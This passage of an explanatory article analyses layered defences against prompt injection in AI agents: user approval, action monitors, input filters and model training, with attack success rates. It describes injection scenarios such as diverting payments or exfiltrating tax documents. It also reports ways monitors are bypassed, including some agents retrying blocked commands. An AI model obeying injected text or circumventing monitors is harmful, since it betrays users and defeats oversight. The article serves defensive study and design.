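Users can catch a malicious action only if the approval request shows what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the requests were uninformative, often because they showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

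According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in production show the user only a raw command on a single line, and some just ask whether to allow "this action". Requests to edit a file are often more informative because they can show the text before and after the change.

For the tax documents, a good request would name the attached files, give the full address and state that the user has never written to that address. It could also warn that the action is permanent, since *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends showing whether the user can undo an action. Software should take these details from the tool call itself, because a hijacked agent writing the description could present the theft as sending the summary.

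### What people do with requests

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are for safe commands, so the high approval rate does not necessarily mean that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they think harder about a plan than about a single command. In addition, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

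Anthropic tested whether people pay attention to permission requests in a study of 1,053 paid software testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor running the study replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only 5% after 50 or more requests. Rejecting 3% of requests at random, the usual rejection rate, would work almost as well as the testers did late in a session.

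This is strong evidence of approval fatigue, but the 13.6% may be too pessimistic. The testers worked in a test environment, so a bad command couldn't damage anything of theirs. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace manual approval with its own monitor.

Code reviewers show a similar pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote fewer comments on specific lines. The code changes hadn't become smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers seem to have become less careful with agents in particular. Experience may also bring useful skills. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn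 on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

People are also bad at noticing that an agent is working against them. In the basic test of *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of deceptive agents, only 8.6% of users perceived the risk, although about 75% felt sure they could spot problems with AI. Experts tended to check the quality of the agent's output but trust the process that produced it. In the inbox example, such a user would check the summary for errors but not what the agent had sent.

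Yan's study had more encouraging results. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unauthorised ones. In a second group, a model approved eight safe actions and participants reviewed the other ten, blocking 53.9% of the unauthorised ones.

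A third group set its own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. It blocked only about 40%, mostly because participants set 81% of the rules to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the unauthorised requests they saw.

These actions came from an overeager agent, not an attacker, and some looked helpful. When participants had to approve each action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% allowed a public post about the user's travels. An attacker would therefore have a better chance of getting approval for an action that looks helpful.

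### One malicious request in a hundred

Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times in a day, and one of the requests, equally likely to come at any point, is malicious. As a simplification, assume that the user catches malicious requests at Anthropic's early rate of 17% during the first 50 requests and at the later rate of 5% during the rest. The chance of catching the malicious one is

0.5 × 17% + 0.5 × 5% = 11%.

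Asking the user for approval less often should keep them more alert, but this only helps if the malicious action still triggers a request. The chance of catching the action is *s* × *c*, where *s* is the chance that it triggers a request and *c* is the chance that the user then rejects it.

| Design | Requests per day | *s* | *c* | Chance of catching the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask about everything | 100 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
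| Ask only about actions outside a sandbox | 16 | 100% | 17% | 17% |
| The same, but the trigger misses 40% of attacks | 16 | 60% | 17% | 10% |
| Ask about a few serious actions, in plain language | 10 | 90% | 54% | 49% |

Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%, which would reduce 100 requests to 16. The user is better off with 16 requests than with 100 only if at least 65% (11/17) of malicious actions still trigger a request.

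The last row is optimistic because it uses the 54% from Yan's second group, where seven of each participant's ten requests were unauthorised. Someone who sees one bad request in ten has less reason to be suspicious. Yan's participants did no better with ten requests than with 18, so in short sessions, clear descriptions may matter more than the number of requests.

Even if a user catches 49% of malicious requests, an attacker who gets one in front of them each working day has only about a 3% chance (0.49⁵) of being caught all five times in a week. Human approval therefore works best for rare, serious actions that software has already checked.

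### Action monitors

An action monitor decides in the user's place and doesn't get tired. Anthropic made one the default in August 2026 for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes its design:

1. Ordinary rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files. They also allow edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later.
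2. For every other action, a monitor model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes the tool outputs and anything the agent has written to explain itself.
3. In a quick first stage, the monitor decides whether to block the action, and blocks it when in doubt.
4. If the first stage flags the action, the monitor reasons about it at more length and makes the final decision.
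5. A blocked agent learns the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software asks the user to step in.

Removing the tool outputs in step 2 is the monitor's main protection against injection. In the inbox example, the monitor never receives the attacker's email, only the user's request for a summary and the agent's pending action of sending tax documents to an unknown address. The software also removes the agent's explanations, so a hijacked agent can't use them to persuade the monitor to allow the action.

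The drawback is that the monitor can't determine where a detail came from. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a particular job number, the monitor can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it guessed.

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 tool calls by its own staff. It measured misses on 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped and on 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

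| Version | Routine actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial data theft missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Of 1,000 routine actions, the first stage alone would block 85, and both stages together would block four. But the second stage also lets through some dangerous actions that the first had caught. The 17% miss rate is based on only about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

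Vague requests make this much worse. In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues tested auto mode on tasks that deliberately left the scope or risk unclear. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission, partly because agents could do the damage by editing project files, which the monitor doesn't check. Among the 160 actions it did check, it still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. This was a stress test, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work, but they show that a monitor can't reliably infer permission the user never clearly gave.

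Auto mode still did far better than the testers in Anthropic's study, blocking 89.0% of the same dangerous commands. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while they blocked only six that it allowed. Blocking every command that either auto mode or a tester blocked would have raised the share to 89.6%.

The evidence on prompt injection is harder to interpret. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models with auto mode on, but even without safeguards only 0.09% succeeded on average, so the monitor had very few successful attacks to prevent.

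The same test is more informative about Auto-review, a similar monitor in OpenAI's Codex, because GPT-5.6 Sol was more vulnerable to the attacks. Auto-review cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, so neither result measures how well the monitors would resist an attacker who adapts to them.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode and shared what had worked. Anthropic then gave the monitor more information about its surroundings. The monitor's miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks, including ones Anthropic had never seen, fell from 12% to 7%. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that a security researcher got past the monitor in August 2026.

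A monitor's effectiveness also depends on how the agent responds to a block. OpenAI tested this by starting agents just after Auto-review had rejected an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, usually by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A hijacked agent might try harder, which is a good reason to have a person step in after a set number of blocks.

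Blocking too much makes an agent less useful. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) found that two monitors that block individual actions reduced completion rates on 500 harmless web tasks by about 4 to 12 percentage points, depending on the agent. Auto mode's low false-alarm rate suggests a smaller loss, and after a false alarm the agent usually just has to try another approach. The monitor also saves time. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

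Like tool restrictions, monitors can miss an attack that only falsifies the content of an action the agent is authorised to take. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Input filters

To train an input filter, developers collect texts with and without injections, label them, and usually fine-tune a small language model to estimate the probability *f*(*x*) that text *x* contains an injection. Training minimises

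−[*y* log *f*(*x*) + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *f*(*x*))]

where *y* is 1 for an injection and 0 for clean text. The developer then chooses a threshold, and software flags anything that scores above it. The clean examples should include harmless text that resembles an attack, such as security articles and to-do lists. Otherwise the filter may learn to flag any sentence that gives an order.

A filter's training data also has to match what the agent reads. A browser agent may see a page as code, as a simplified list of its elements or as a screenshot, and an injection can be in any of them. Researchers created *WAInjectBench* (2025) because filters for general text and images had rarely been tested on web agents. Attacks also change over time, so *BrowseSafe++* (2026) records when a production system detected each of its injections. A developer can use such dates to train a filter on older attacks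 and test it on newer ones, which is closer to how it would be used in practice.

OpenAI says that filters don't usually catch fully developed attacks, and compares the task to detecting a lie. An email might mention a recent meeting, list some ordinary tasks and claim that the assistant has permission to send employee data to a compliance system. Whether this is an attack depends on whether the meeting took place, the system is real and anyone gave permission. A filter can't tell from the email, and more training examples wouldn't help, because an honest email could use the same words.

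AutoDojo's results support the objection, since even its weak adaptive attacker got past filters far more often than static attacks did.

The other problem is false alarms, which can outnumber the attacks caught because most content is harmless. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 emails contain an injection, and a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags nine attacks and about 100 legitimate emails. If the software discards every flagged email, the user loses about 11 legitimate emails for every attack stopped. Raising the filter's threshold for flagging would save some of those emails but let more attacks through.

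Discarding flagged content can do harm even when the filter is right. An attacker who adds an injection to a shared document could prevent the agent from using the rest of it, including facts the user needs. Anthropic's filter for Claude Code therefore leaves flagged content in place and adds a warning to treat it with suspicion and return to the user's request. This preserves the useful information, but the agent still reads the injection, so the protection depends on how the model responds. Anthropic's monitor, which doesn't receive the content, provides a second check.

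Filters still help against low-effort attacks sent to many people. Suppose an attacker sends one injection to 100,000 inboxes and it works 1% of the time, compromising 1,000 agents. If the developer sees the first few cases and updates the filter to catch 95% of the remaining copies, the total falls to about 50, and the attacker has to write a new injection. OpenAI says it can rapidly update its filters and monitors with information about new attacks, whereas retraining a model takes longer.

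Software can discard flagged content or warn the agent about it. It could also withdraw the agent's permission to send messages or make payments for the rest of the task, or require the user's approval for these actions. A false alarm would then result in one extra request to the user instead of a lost email.

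## How much each layer adds when they are combined

A developer can train the model, restrict its tools, filter what it reads and ask the user to approve payments, all in the same agent. An attack then does harm only if it gets past every one of these layers. The probability of that is

P(harm) = P(model fooled) × P(check 1 misses | model fooled) × P(check 2 misses | model fooled and check 1 missed) × …

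How much each layer after the first adds depends on how often it misses attacks that have already got past the earlier layers. This rate can be very different from how often it misses attacks in general.

Suppose that 10% of injections get the model to request a payment to the attacker, and that users reject 60% of malicious payments when asked to confirm them. If users also reject 60% of the payments requested because of these injections, 10% × 40% = 4% of injections do harm. But injections that fool the model may also look normal to users. If users reject only 20% of these payments, 10% × 80% = 8% of injections do harm.

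The 60% and the 20% can both be true of the same user. For example, the developer might have 1,000 attacks, 800 crude and 200 well disguised. The developer runs them all against the model and, in a separate test, shows users the payment request each attack aims for.

| Attacks | Number | Fool the model | Get past users in the separate test | Get past both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crude | 800 | 16 | 220 | 4.4 |
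| Disguised | 200 | 84 | 180 | 75.6 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 400 | 80 |

In their own test, users catch 60% of 1,000 requests. But they catch only 20% of the 100 attacks that fool the model, because 84 of those attacks are disguised. Among disguised attacks, and separately among undisguised ones, the model and the user fail independently. Their failures are correlated overall only because disguised attacks are harder for both.

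Testing each layer separately can't show what share of attacks would get past both. If 10% of attacks fool the model and 40% get past the user, anywhere from 0% to 10% could do both.

The formula also gives the share of attacks that a layer prevents, which is the chance that an attack reaches the layer times the chance that the layer then catches it. Even an excellent monitor prevents few attacks if the model in front of it already resists nearly all of them.

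### Why the same attacks get past several layers

Layers tend to fail together when they rely on the same evidence. For example, a forged approval in an email can get past the model, a filter and the user.

Layers built from similar models may also share weaknesses, so wording that confuses the agent could confuse the monitor too. Anthropic reduces this risk in Claude Code by not passing tool outputs to the monitor.

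An adaptive attacker makes the layers' failures more correlated, because the attacker keeps only the injections that get past every layer. The correlation is strongest when a later check depends on the model itself, as when the model decides whether to request approval.

A software rule that allows payments only to saved accounts fails for different reasons than the model does, such as an omission in the list. The wording of an email doesn't affect which payments the rule allows, so it should miss about the same share of persuasive attacks as crude ones, unless the attacker picks a goal that the rule permits.

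### Eight defences tested separately

He and colleagues compared eight defences on AgentDojo, with Qwen3-4B as the agent. They ran each of five static attacks on 420 task pairs and measured benign utility on 97 ordinary tasks. The first two columns are averages over the five attacks.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.29% | 44.48% | 61.86% |
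| Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text in the prompt | 29.14% | 43.33% | 57.73% |
| DataSentinel, an input filter | 23.38% | 36.10% | 57.73% |
| Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request | 17.10% | 49.14% | 60.82% |
| PromptGuard, an input filter | 10.29% | 25.52% | 63.92% |
| MELON, which reruns the agent without the user's request | 3.86% | 37.67% | 54.64% |
| PIGuard, an input filter | 3.33% | 33.76% | 63.92% |
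| CaMeL, which plans before reading untrusted data | 1.71% | 37.05% | 57.73% |
| PIPETTE's trained agent | 0.48% | 57.86% | 64.95% |

The trained agent did best on all three measures. But He and colleagues developed it themselves, and they trained it on AgentDyn, which shares AgentDojo's tools for email, calendars, banking and files. (It also had the lowest average attack success rate on Agent Security Bench, a separate benchmark, at 0.70%.)

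This comparison also used only static attacks, which makes the filters in particular look stronger than they are. On a different model, Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search succeeded against PIGuard in 71% of cases. CaMeL's restrictions should hold up better than a filter against adaptive attacks, and CaMeL might even do better than the trained agent. The gap between those two is small here, with CaMeL compromised in 36 of 2,100 cases and the trained agent in 10.

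The utility columns show that PromptGuard and PIGuard did no harm to ordinary tasks, but utility under attack fell sharply because the software discarded the entire tool output whenever they flagged it, including facts the user needed. MELON and CaMeL can block legitimate tool calls that depend on what the agent has read. On ordinary tasks, runs with MELON also took two to three and a half times as long as undefended ones. PIGuard added 1 to 1.5 seconds per run, and the trained agent took about as long as the original.

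The table doesn't show how any two defences would work together, because He and colleagues tested each one alone. Their results for individual attacks do allow an upper limit to be estimated for the success rate against one pair, PromptGuard and PIGuard. PromptGuard stopped two of the five attacks completely but let through 31.19% of the attack that imitates the format of the agent's tools. PIGuard let through 4.29% of that one. If the software discarded whatever either filter flagged, an attack would have to get past both, so its success rate should be no higher than the lower of the two. Averaged over the five attacks, that limit is about 1.05%, less than a third of PIGuard's rate alone. The software would also discard more content, so utility under attack would probably be 23% or lower.

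The results are much less informative about adding a filter to the trained agent. PIGuard lets through a tenth of the attacks that work on the undefended agent. If it also lets through a tenth of those that work on the trained agent, the attack success rate falls from 0.48% to about 0.05%. But if it misses all ten cases that fool the trained agent, the rate stays at 0.48%.

### Google's test of training with a warning

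*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of adversarial training combined with a warning in the prompt. Google DeepMind had trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of successful injections from its automated attackers. The warning came after the untrusted content and told the model not to reveal the user's private information.

In the main test, the attacker tried to leak a user's passport number through the agent's calendar tool, which was deliberately left out of training. The attacker used a TAP search of about 2,160 queries to find an injection for the trained model. Google then measured how often one injection worked across many conversations not used in the search.

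| Model | Without the warning | With the warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0, before this training | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5, with the training | 94.6% | 6.2% |

If the two defences had worked independently, 10.8% of the attacks that beat the trained model would still have succeeded with the warning in place, giving an overall attack success rate of 10.2%. The actual rate was 6.2%, so the defences worked better together than independence would predict. The training appears almost useless without the warning, but with it, the trained model's attack success rate was about 43% lower than the older model's.

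One possible explanation is that the trained model responds more strongly to the warning because Google used the same warning to write the safe responses in the training examples. Another is that Gemini 2.5 is better at following instructions in general, including warnings. The study has no results for Gemini 2.5 without the adversarial training, which would be needed to separate these explanations.

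Training helped more when the attack used a tool from the training data. When the attacker tried to leak the number by email, which was one of those tools, TAP's success rate fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5. Older injections, optimised against Gemini 2.0, worked 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues point out that this test alone would have made Gemini 2.5 look much more robust than it was.

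The 6.2% result has a drawback, because a model that follows the warning may also refuse to send private information to someone the user trusts, even though the task often requires it. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning is too closely fitted to their simple test, in which the attacker needs only one extra tool call. The warning is outside the model's weights, but it works only if the model follows it. If an injection gets past both defences, nothing else stops the tool from running.

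### Anthropic's rates with and without safeguards

In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude for Chrome, its browser agent, against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. Without safeguards outside the model, 8.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The product's original safeguards reduced this to 7.6%, and improved ones to 1.4%. Across four models, the original safeguards missed 78% to 95% of the attacks that would have succeeded without them, and the improved ones missed 14% to 20%. The improved safeguards worked about as well with the most robust of the four models as with the others, so this test shows little sign that the model and the safeguards tend to fail on the same attacks.

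Safeguards helped less with agents that operate a computer through its screen. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat, gives a 17.8% success rate for a single attack attempt without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's later computer-use tests used 14, so the safeguards may have protected only three more scenarios. According to manveerc's *The Prompt Injection Problem*, the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives a computer-use attack success rate of 8% for one attempt with every safeguard on, and 50% with unlimited attempts.

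The model itself soon improved by far more. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a single-attempt attack success rate of 0.43% for that model in computer use without safeguards.

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 has the most detailed comparison. For coding and computer use, Anthropic switched on its input filters, which it calls prompt injection probes. For browser use, it switched on auto mode, which combines these filters with an action monitor.

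| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without and with safeguards | Scenarios with a success, without and with safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64%, 0% | 10, 0 (of 110) |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07%, 0.07% | 2, 2 (of 14) |
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26%, 2.05% | 31, 18 (of 40) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%, 12.80% | 38, 36 (of 40) |

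In computer use, only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded without the filters, so there was almost nothing for them to prevent. Against the stronger coding attacker, the filters cut the success rate by 44 percentage points, but they protected only two more scenarios because an attacker with 200 attempts needs just one to work. At the average success rates, the attacker would need about eight attempts with the filters instead of two without them. That helps mainly if the developer notices the failed attempts and stops the attacker.

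These coding tests are deliberately harsh. Gray Swan built the attacker and trained it on the same 40 scenarios it later attacked, and a real attacker would rarely know so much about the target. The browser test is easier because its attacks came from earlier tests on Claude Opus 4.7 and didn't adapt to the newer models. No attack succeeded against auto mode in 110 scenarios, but it could still fail in up to about 3.3% of similar ones.

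The Decoder reported that no browser attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 across 129 scenarios, and suggested that the model was nearly immune in Anthropic's own software. Auto mode was on for that result, so it reflects the combined protection of the model and auto mode. In the September test, attacks succeeded on Opus 5 in seven of 110 browser scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode.

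### The filter's miss rate depends on the model

Anthropic ran the stronger coding attacker against four models, all of which reasoned before acting. The last column divides the attack success rate with filters by the rate without them, which estimates what share of the attacks that succeed against the model alone also get past the filters.

| Model | Without filters | With filters | Share the filters missed |
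| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 81% |

Without the filters, Sonnet 5 was by far the most robust model. With them, attacks on it still succeeded 15.76% of the time. That is four times the 3.9% expected if the filters had missed 20% of successful attacks, as they did on Opus 5.

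This is what correlated failure would look like. Nearly every attack works on Opus 5, including obvious injections that a filter catches easily. Sonnet 5 already resists most of the obvious ones, so the attacks left for the filter to stop are mainly hard to recognise. The filters may also work differently with each model, which could explain part of the gap.

The filters also change the order of the models. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate without filters, and Fable 5.1 had the lowest with them. A developer who chose a model from tests without filters and then added them would have chosen the wrong one for this attacker.

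Comparing figures from different system cards is riskier than comparing models within one. VentureBeat reported that no coding attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded over 200 attempts in February. manveerc credits similar results for Sonnet 4.6 to the structured format of code, which supposedly makes injections easy to detect. The stronger attacker's 90.93% success rate against a newer model in a coding environment counts against this explanation, and the February attacker was probably too weak.

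Benchmarks also change. The Decoder reported a 2.0% failure rate for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. Two months later, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model.

Newer system cards provide little information about how much safeguards add. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better in every prompt injection test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 roughly matched Anthropic's larger models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. Most of the Haiku tests left out the production safeguards, so they don't show how much other layers add to the model's own resistance.

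### When one safeguard weakens another

Adding a layer can also make an agent easier to hijack. Fable 5.1 has classifiers that block high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology. When one blocks a request, an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifiers are meant to stop users from misusing the model, but they also affect which model reads an attacker's text.

In the browser test without safeguards against injection, an older model took over in about 16% of Fable 5.1's 1,100 attempts. Those attempts produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks. The success rate was therefore about 12% when an older model took over and 0.9% when Fable 5.1 did all the work:

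(0.16 × 12%) + (0.84 × 0.9%) ≈ 2.7%

which matches the reported 2.64% apart from rounding. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through the older model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

Fable 5.1 may be slightly less robust than these figures suggest. An injection that asks a coding agent to do something dangerous is more likely to trigger the cybersecurity classifier, so the requests left for Fable 5.1 may have contained milder attacks. But in Gray Swan's benchmark, where nearly a quarter of requests went to an older model, the attack success rate was the same either way. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

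One remedy is to block fewer requests. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fewer requests should therefore reach the older model. Other remedies are to send blocked requests to a model that is at least as resistant to injection or to give the fallback model fewer permissions.

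### Combinations that still need testing

An ablation is a test that switches off one layer at a time to show what each contributes. Some layers have had one. The test of Codex's action monitor, for example, implies that it missed about 31% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. But none of these studies or system cards has an ablation for the following:

- **Confirmation by real users, after a trained model.** The people in Anthropic's and Yan's experiments reviewed planted commands or the actions of an overeager agent. Nobody measured how many they would catch among attacks that had already fooled a robust model.
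- **Tool restrictions around an adversarially trained model.** Shi and colleagues recommend combining training with a design such as CaMeL, but they didn't test the two together.
- **Anthropic's action monitor in the browser, with the filters already on.** The browser test switched both on at once, so the monitor may have stopped many attacks or none.

A team can measure these overlaps on its own agent by running every check on every test attack and recording each verdict, even when an earlier layer has already blocked the attack. It can then count how many attacks get past any combination of layers. The team should also run the adaptive attacker against the complete agent, because logs from a weaker setup don't contain the injections the attacker would find against the full one.

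The test needs many attacks. If 2% of them get past the model, 1,000 attacks leave only 20 for measuring the next check, and it takes 5,000 to get 100. Running the later checks only on attacks that got past the model in earlier rounds takes less work and gives a rough answer.

### Choosing layers for two agents

If an agent reads the user's inbox and writes a summary, the developer should withhold the send function and stop the agent from loading images or links. The agent then can't send out tax documents from the inbox even if the model follows every injected instruction, so an action monitor or a confirmation step would add nothing against that attack.

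The attacker can still try to falsify the summary, for example by getting the agent to report that a supplier's bank details have changed. Protection against this depends mainly on the model, so the developer should choose one for its robustness to adaptive attacks and how well it performs when it is not under attack. An input filter is worth adding if it warns the agent instead of deleting the email. The summary should also show who sent each message and link to the original, so the user can check a surprising claim before acting on it.

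An agent that pays bills and sends email needs more layers. Whether those layers fail for different reasons matters more than their order. Suppose attackers use 1,000 injections to try to divert a payment, and the developer starts with a rule that allows payments only to suppliers whose names the user has saved.

| Layer | Catches when tested alone | Catches of the attacks that reach it | Attacks left |
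| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained model | 98% | 98% | 20 |
| Saved supplier names only | 80% | 80% | 4 |
| Action monitor | 70% | 25% | 3 |
| Confirmation step | 50% | 33% | 2 |

Multiplying the rates at which attacks pass each layer separately gives 0.6 successful attacks out of 1,000, but two get through. The four attacks that pass the rule are all invoices that name a regular supplier but give the attacker's account number. The user asked the agent to pay that supplier, so the payment looks normal to the monitor and the user.

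The developer would do better to change the rule than to add another monitor, which would probably miss the same invoices. Under the new rule, the software ignores the account number on the invoice and pays the one on file, which stops all four attacks before they reach the monitor. Someone then has to confirm the number by phone whenever a supplier changes banks or the user adds a new supplier.

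The monitor and the confirmation step are still useful for payments the rule can't settle, such as an unusually large bill from a real supplier. The software should ask for approval only in those cases and show the amount next to those of earlier bills, so the user gets a few informative requests a month instead of one for every bill.

Email actions need to be divided similarly. The agent can reply without approval to the person who wrote to it, as long as the reply has no attachments and the agent hasn't opened other private files for that task. It needs approval to email a new address or attach a file. Once an input filter has flagged something the agent read, every message and payment needs approval. To keep phishing links out of replies that don't need approval, the software can remove links the user didn't supply or send those replies to the user as drafts.
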